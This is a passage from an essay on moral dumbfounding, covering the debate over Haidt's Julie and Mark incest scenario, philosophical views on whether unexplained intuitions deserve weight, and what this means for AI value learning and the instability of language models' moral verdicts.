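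Haidt and Hersh had found the opposite, that feelings predicted condemnation and perceived harm did not. The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. A tendency to gag is narrower than feeling bothered, and Stanley and colleagues, who asked people how disgusted they felt, found a very strong link between disgust and condemnation, though people may say they are disgusted partly because they disapprove.

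Beliefs about harm raise the same difficulty, because the 2015 students gave their verdict four weeks before the credulity check. They could have condemned the siblings first and concluded later that the relationship was bound to suffer. Gray, Schein and Ward argued in 2014 that people automatically see harm in supposedly harmless wrongs, such as having sex with a corpse or covering a Bible with faeces. *Moralization and harmification*, from Gray's research group, describes these as intuitive perceptions of real suffering, not laboured excuses. *The theory of dyadic morality* (Schein and Gray, 2017) developed this work into a theory in which acts that seem harmful come to seem wrong, and vice versa.

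Critics who prefer Haidt's later theory, which recognises several separate moral concerns, replied in *Volkswagen moral psychology*, an essay on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. They accuse Gray's group of switching between a weak claim, which counts almost anything bad as harm, and a much stronger one. If damage to a holy book counts as harm, it is not surprising that people find harm wherever they find wrong. This objection is weaker against Royzman and colleagues, who asked specifically about the siblings' relationship.

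Gutierrez and Giner-Sorolla (2007) suggested why judging an act wrong might lead people to believe it is harmful. People are torn over a private, consensual act that breaks a taboo, and presuming that it hurts someone makes it easier to condemn. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may have happened in their interviews, but say it makes no difference, because someone who sincerely believes that the siblings will suffer has a reason to condemn them wherever the belief came from.

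Haidt's critics are right if the question is whether people have reasons. But Haidt also wanted to know what causes people to condemn the act, and a belief they form afterward cannot be the cause. Stanley and colleagues changed what people thought about before judging, and this shifted the ratings by less than half a point.

People can also be dumbfounded about an act they expect to cause terrible harm. The anthropologists Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe communities in Madagascar where people believe that incest makes crops fail, canoes overturn and children die. They told a couple of villagers about siblings who were separated at birth and later had sex without knowing they were related. The villagers did not blame the pair but still expected disaster for their families. When the anthropologists asked why incest has such effects, people could not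 give a satisfactory answer.

Astuti and Bloch think incest seems to attack kinship itself, and with it the idea that any rules are binding. They suggest that Haidt's American students may have been struggling with a similar thought. The credulity check would not detect this worry, since its questions are only about the siblings and those close to them. But Astuti and Bloch's evidence comes from long fieldwork in Madagascar, and they did not test their idea on American students.

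### Endorsing a reason and judging by it

In *Reasons or Rationalisations* (2020), McHugh, McGann and colleagues argue that Royzman's test counts people as having a reason too easily. In their example, Pat refuses to go swimming because getting changed and dried is too much effort. When a friend adds that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, Pat, who has already decided, says "Yeah exactly!" Similarly, when a researcher raises the possibility that the siblings may suffer, participants who agree may not have condemned the siblings for that reason.

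McHugh and colleagues therefore wanted participants to state a reason unprompted before it counted. In the largest of their three online surveys, 502 people judged Julie and Mark, wrote down why, read counter-arguments and reached the critical slide. There, 88 chose "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". They also answered Royzman's questions about harm and norms. McHugh and colleagues then compared different rules for excluding people who had a reason:

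| Who is excluded | People left | Dumbfounded | Share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 502 | 88 | 17.5% |
| Anyone who endorsed the harm or norm principle (Royzman's rule) | 84 | 9 | 10.7% |
| Anyone who both endorsed a principle and stated it unprompted | 294 | 52 | 17.7% |
| The same, but harm counts only for people who also apply it to other risky activities | 345 | 69 | 20.0% |

Nine people still counted as dumbfounded under Royzman's rule, though some of them may have answered carelessly. The main disagreement is about 43 of the 52 dumbfounded people in the third row, who had endorsed the harm or norm principle when asked but had not written it down themselves. Royzman would say that they had a reason, while McHugh and colleagues would say that this has not been shown.

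McHugh and colleagues' main evidence against Royzman's rule comes from people who approved of the siblings' act. Of the 125 who chose "There is nothing wrong", 66 had endorsed one of the principles, so the rule excluded them for having a reason to condemn the act, even though they had not condemned it. When McHugh and colleagues excluded only people who had also stated the principle, they removed just seven of the 125.

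This shows that people can endorse a principle without basing their judgment on it. But excluding people who approve of the act cannot hide any dumbfounding, because they have no condemnation to defend. They may also have weighed the reason and found it too weak. Someone can think that a friend's divorce will hurt the children without thinking the divorce is wrong.

The same figures also partly support Royzman. Of the 84 people who endorsed neither principle, 59 (70%) saw nothing wrong with the act, compared with 66 (16%) of the other 418. Beliefs about harm and norms were closely associated with the verdict, as they were among Royzman's students, even if some people formed the belief about harm to fit the verdict.

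Requiring people to write down their reason also creates errors. Someone with two reasons may type only one, and people can judge by principles they never mention. McHugh and colleagues say that people taking an online survey face no immediate social pressure, but the critical slide's reminder that nobody was harmed still discourages an answer about harm. Some of the 43 may have meant that they could think of no *other* reason.

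### Boxing and other harms that people accept

The last row of the table depends on a further test. McHugh and colleagues asked participants whether boxing is wrong, whether contact sports such as rugby are wrong, and how they would rate two people doing something that could harm either of them. They reasoned that anyone who condemns Julie and Mark for risking harm should condemn these too. Almost nobody does, and in an earlier survey of 111 people, only one applied the harm principle in all three answers.

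This is a poor test of why someone condemns incest. Plenty of people enjoy boxing but condemn drunk driving because of the harm it can do. They may care about who bears the risk, what makes it worth taking, and what kind of harm it is, such as a physical injury or damage to a family. The answers show that people reject a blanket ban on risky activities, but Royzman and colleagues never said that people accept one. McHugh and colleagues concede that people may hold narrower principles about particular harms. The 52 in the third row are therefore a better estimate than the 69 in the fourth.

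Royzman has since argued against explaining morality by harm alone. In 2022, Royzman and Borislow described "wrongless harms", harmful acts that people do not consider immoral. For each condition that other theorists had proposed to distinguish wrongful harm from other harm, they found harmful acts that met the condition but people still accepted. Kürthy and Sousa (2024), in *The deflationary model of harm and moral wrongdoing*, responded that people condemn harm when they consider it unjust, and ran two studies that they say support this. Royzman and Borislow replied that the new results also fit their own account, which they had developed partly to explain wrongless harms.

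Either view makes it harder to explain by harm alone why people condemn Julie and Mark. Both siblings consented, so it isn't obvious that either treated the other unjustly. Two old friends who sleep together on holiday may also put a valued relationship at risk, but far fewer people would call that immoral. People may well condemn the siblings more strongly because they expect them to suffer, but being siblings must also matter in some other way, most plausibly because of the norm against incest.

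## What unexplained judgments tell someone who wants to learn human values

Haidt's model describes how people judge, so it leaves open how much weight a judgment deserves when the person can't defend it, and philosophers disagree about this. Anyone who trains an AI system on people's moral judgments has to decide how much weight to give such judgments, because the training data will include some like the one on Julie and Mark.

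### Whether an unexplained judgment deserves weight

Philosophers often test moral theories against intuitions about particular cases. One well-known objection to utilitarianism is that it might require a sheriff to frame an innocent man to stop a mob from lynching half a dozen others. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) questions whether intuitions should be used to test theories in this way. He agrees with Haidt that people judge Julie and Mark by intuition.

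Singer then turns to the trolley problem. Most people reject pushing the stranger off the bridge, but would throw a switch to divert the trolley towards one person instead of five. The psychologist Joshua Greene scanned people's brains and found more activity in emotional areas when they considered "personal" harms such as pushing. Singer explains that our ancestors evolved a strong reaction to hitting, pushing and strangling because violence took those forms in the small groups they lived in. Nobody could kill by throwing a switch until the last century or two. He thinks it makes no moral difference how long a way of killing has been possible, so he sees no point in looking for a principle that justifies both reactions.

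Singer denies that such reactions are evidence of what is right, but he doesn't claim that evolution shows what is right. His point, applied to Julie and Mark, resembles the argument about evolved disgust that Paxton, Ungar and Greene gave some of their participants.

An evolved reaction can still be a good guide. Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, shares many of Singer's doubts but points out that an animal's inborn fear of predators comes from its ancestors' trial and error. That fear may serve the animal better than anything it could learn for itself.

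Singer also needs some intuitions of his own. He treats the belief that five deaths are worse than one differently from the intuitions he rejects, arguing that evolution gave people no general love of mankind that could explain it. He calls it a rational intuition, but admits it is hard to say what makes a moral judgment rational. His best-known argument, that people should give far more to famine relief, relies on a judgment about one case. *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics* (2015) points out that the argument starts from the claim that a man should muddy his suit to save a drowning child. If that judgment counts as evidence, Singer needs a better reason to dismiss others than that they are immediate and concern a particular case.

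Kass (1998), in *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, an essay against human cloning, had already defended the opposite view. Kass grants that "revulsion is not an argument" but thinks that in crucial cases it expresses a wisdom that reason cannot fully put into words. He asks whether anyone can give an argument adequate to the horror of father-daughter incest, even with consent, or of eating human flesh. He says that failing to give one does not make the horror suspect, so on his view a dumbfounded student has no reason to be embarrassed. He distrusts people who explain the wrongness of incest only by its genetic risks.

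But many white Americans once felt the same horror at interracial marriage. Kass admits that people now calmly accept some things that used to repel them, yet he offers no reliable way to tell wise horror from prejudice. He treats widespread revulsion as evidence of wrongdoing and leaves his opponents to prove otherwise. His examples also include murder and rape, which anyone can condemn by pointing to the harm done to the victim, even if that argument isn't *fully* adequate.

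Railton (2014), in *The affective dog and its rational tale*, explains how people could be right to trust a feeling they cannot account for. He cites neuroscience research suggesting that the brain's affective system keeps learning from experience and updating its evaluations of possible actions. Greene reports Railton's example of a lawyer who senses that she is losing a jury, abandons her usual detached style and wins. Railton thinks Julie and Mark were playing Russian roulette with their relationship. Jacobson also called them reckless, but Railton's account adds why people might sense the danger without being able to name it.

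Greene agrees that intuitions can be smart in this way, but only if people learned them from representative cases and from feedback that matches what they value. Otherwise, habits can persist after they stop being useful. For example, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food may keep pressing it when it is full, because the pressing itself has come to feel good.

Intuitions about incest do badly on both conditions, since few people have seen how consensual sex between adult siblings turns out, and most of the feedback they get is other people's disgust. They do know something about how sex affects friendships and how secrets affect families, so their unease may rest on real experience. But Haidt's story removes the usual consequences, and Greene warns that in such unusual cases an intuition may be the right answer to a different question. Railton himself accepts that learned responses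 are only as good as the experience behind them. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* goes further and argues that philosophers who appeal to an intuition must still give reasons for trusting it, however sophisticated the learning that produced it.

### Three people with the same verdict

Value learning means inferring what people value from their judgments or choices, so that an AI system can act on those values. In the simplest version, developers collect many judgments, train a model to predict them, and use its predictions in situations nobody has judged.

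Suppose Carla, Dev and Ella read about Julie and Mark and all call the act wrong. Carla expects it to damage the siblings' relationship eventually. Dev thinks people should keep to their community's rules about family life, and his community forbids incest. Ella's only objection is her feeling of aversion. If she thought about it long enough, she would decide that this feeling is no basis for condemning anyone.

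| | Carla | Dev | Ella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict today | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| If they become convinced that nobody was or will be harmed | Not wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| If the community drops its rule | Wrong | Not wrong | Wrong |
| If they have a month to think it over | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |

A model trained only on today's verdicts gets the same label from all three people. Suppose an elderly brother and sister tell an AI system that they have lived happily as a couple for thirty years. Judging by the labels, all three would condemn the couple. But Carla might not if she believed them, and Ella would not after a month's thought.

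Asking each person to explain their judgment can make their values harder to learn. Ella may cite harm to the family because other people accept that sort of reason. If an interviewer insists that nobody was harmed, Carla may say she has no reason, as many of Royzman's students did. The record would then list Ella as worried about harm and Carla as dumbfounded.

Asking what would change their verdict helps more. An interviewer could ask Carla how likely she thinks harm is, and then what she would say if thirty years had passed without any. The question about likelihood should come first, because an assurance she doesn't believe won't change her answer. Turiel's question about whether an act would be OK if there were no rule against it would distinguish Dev from someone who thinks incest is inherently wrong, although both might say that incest "breaks a norm". The interviewer could ask Ella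 a month later whether she still wants to judge people by that feeling.

*In Defense of Intuition*, Blumenthal-Barby's report of a 2016 lecture by Railton, describes how he used a follow-up question in this way with trolley cases. About 70% of people would throw the switch, but only about 30% would push the man off the footbridge. In another version, the only way to stop terrorists with bombs is to push a fellow bus passenger into them, and about 70% would do it. These verdicts look inconsistent. Railton then asked people whether they would trust a friend more or less if the friend had done each of these things. Trust stayed about the same for the switch, fell for the footbridge and rose for the bus. People seem to have been judging what sort of person would do each thing, which the verdicts alone did not reveal. Blumenthal-Barby notes that this leaves open whether people *should* judge actions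 that way.

Such questions have limits. Ella can only guess what she will think in a month, and the Czech students who waited two minutes hardly changed their ratings. Many real people will also be a mix of Carla, Dev and Ella.

### Why behaviour does not separate values from errors

Even complete answers to these questions would leave a problem that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann describe in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Their argument is about agents in general, not Haidt's story. They model a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour, including mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, π, and has to find a planner and a reward function for which p(R) = π.

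Many pairs of goals and decision methods fit any behaviour perfectly, so more observations of the same person cannot rule them out. The person may be fully rational and want to do exactly what they do. They may want the exact opposite and get every decision wrong. Or they may want nothing and follow a fixed routine.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this kind of problem, doesn't help here. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The three absurd pairs contain little more than that, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. A realistic account of someone's wants and biases will probably be more complicated.

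Ella's verdict has the same ambiguity. She may value siblings not having sex and judge accordingly, or she may have no such value and be misled by disgust. Her change of mind a month later doesn't settle which is true, because she could have corrected an error or talked herself out of something she cared about. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions about what counts as a value and what counts as a mistake, and that behaviour alone cannot supply them.

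The philosophers disagree about these assumptions. Singer would probably treat Ella's aversion as an error. Kass would suspect that she had rationalised away a sound reaction. Railton would want to know what experience had produced the aversion before deciding. A developer could instead assume that people's values are whatever they endorse after calm reflection on accurate information. That would be a sensible choice for Ella, but no amount of data about her could show that it was correct.

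### Learning from verdicts

Most attempts to teach machines about morality have started with verdicts. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) looked for moral opinions that the language model BERT had picked up from its training text. They converted questions such as "Should I lie?" into BERT's internal numerical representations, found the direction along which these varied most, and scored other phrases by their position along it. The scores correlated well with people's answers. In one comparison, 29 students answered yes or no to moral questions, and the human score for each question was the share who said yes. If every student said no, the score was zero, whatever their reasons. Schramowski and colleagues warn against using such models for moral advice.

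Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI first released in 2021, gave a short verdict such as "It's wrong" on almost any situation a user typed in. The team trained it on Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations. In 2022, Zeerak Talat and colleagues objected that Delphi turned a description of what crowdworkers think into something that reads like moral instruction. In a 2025 journal version, Jiang's team reported that Delphi handled unfamiliar situations better than off-the-shelf language models but had little cultural awareness and many biases. Its training labels also have the problem that came up with Carla, Dev and Ella, since a one-line verdict doesn't record what would change it.

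Language models' verdicts can be unstable too. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, irrelevant passages before moral questions. Some passages were pleasant and others were unpleasant, such as a description of a foul smell. On 500 situations from Norm Bank, unpleasant passages raised the probability that the small model Qwen3-4B answered "It's wrong" by more than 20 percentage points on average, but had no reliable effect on the larger GPT-4.1. On another test, one model became over 30 percentage points less likely to choose the moral option in clear-cut cases. Neutral passages alone produced much of that drop, so extra text of any kind seems to have disrupted the model's answers.

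Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, suggests a better standard than matching labels. He describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as the ability to reliably detect ethically relevant features and respond to them appropriately. By that standard, a system that had learned Carla's values would change its answer after finding out that nobody was harmed, but not because of a bad smell.

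Averaging can hide this instability. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of moral violations and recorded how likely each model was to call either one worse. They tested whether the choices fitted a consistent ranking, so that a model which rated A worse than B and B worse than C also rated A worse than C. Each model judged 12 sets of pairs. Of the 60 sets of choices, 36 loosely fitted a single ranking, but only eight did when every choice had to have at least 90% probability. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

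Wasson and colleagues read each model's choice from the first word or word fragment of its answer, before it could write out any reasoning. Other researchers have found that models may reach different conclusions if they reason first. When the team averaged each model's choices, four of the five models appeared to have neat, very similar rankings, with physical harm as the worst violation. But the structure in the averages matched none of the individual sets of choices. Averaging people's verdicts carries a similar risk. A learner that pooled the verdicts of Carla, Dev and Ella could end up with a set of values that none of them holds.

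None of these experiments tested for moral dumbfounding, and even if they had, they would not show why people condemn Julie and Mark. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) found that 14 models represent concerns such as care, loyalty and sanctity separately. They say this supports theories of human morality with several moral concerns over theories based on harm. But the models learned from text by people who already use different words for these concerns. A person could write about sanctity and still condemn an act because it seems harmful.

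### Learning from reasons and reflection

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman describe a way to collect people's values directly. A chatbot interviews people about how an AI system should respond to a difficult question, such as a request for advice about abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to in that situation and writes up the answer as a value. Other participants then say whether someone who moved from one value to another would have become wiser. These answers form a moral graph, a map of which values people consider wiser in which situations. The researchers tried this with 500 Americans, and 89% said the process represented them well.

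A moral graph would separate Carla, who cares about the relationship, from Dev, who cares about shared rules. Ella is harder to place because the chatbot might encourage her to come up with a respectable value that has nothing to do with her verdict. Other people might then vote for that value, and they may be right that it is wise, but it would not be evidence of what Ella values. The study did not use dumbfounding cases, so it doesn't show how often this would happen.

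Reflective equilibrium, a method the philosopher John Rawls made famous, allows people to reject some of their first judgments. They compare their judgments with a moral theory and revise either one until the two fit. Ella could drop her verdict because it conflicts with her other beliefs about harmless private acts, or she could keep it and give up the general principle. Singer objects that the method treats intuitions as data, as if a moral theory had to explain them the way a scientific theory explains observations. Norman Daniels defended a wider version, in which people also consider arguments about where their intuitions came from. Singer accepts this version if it allows people to reject all their ordinary moral beliefs, but thinks it is then hardly a distinctive method.

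Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have an AI system do the reflecting. The system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and it would act where those wishes agree. It could therefore discount Ella's verdict before she had rejected it herself. But nobody could check the prediction against Ella's own conclusions, because she never spent a month thinking the story over. The system would also need assumptions about which changes of mind count as improvements, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that it could not learn assumptions of that sort from behaviour. If people's extrapolated wishes about Julie and Mark still conflicted, the system would have no shared verdict to act on.
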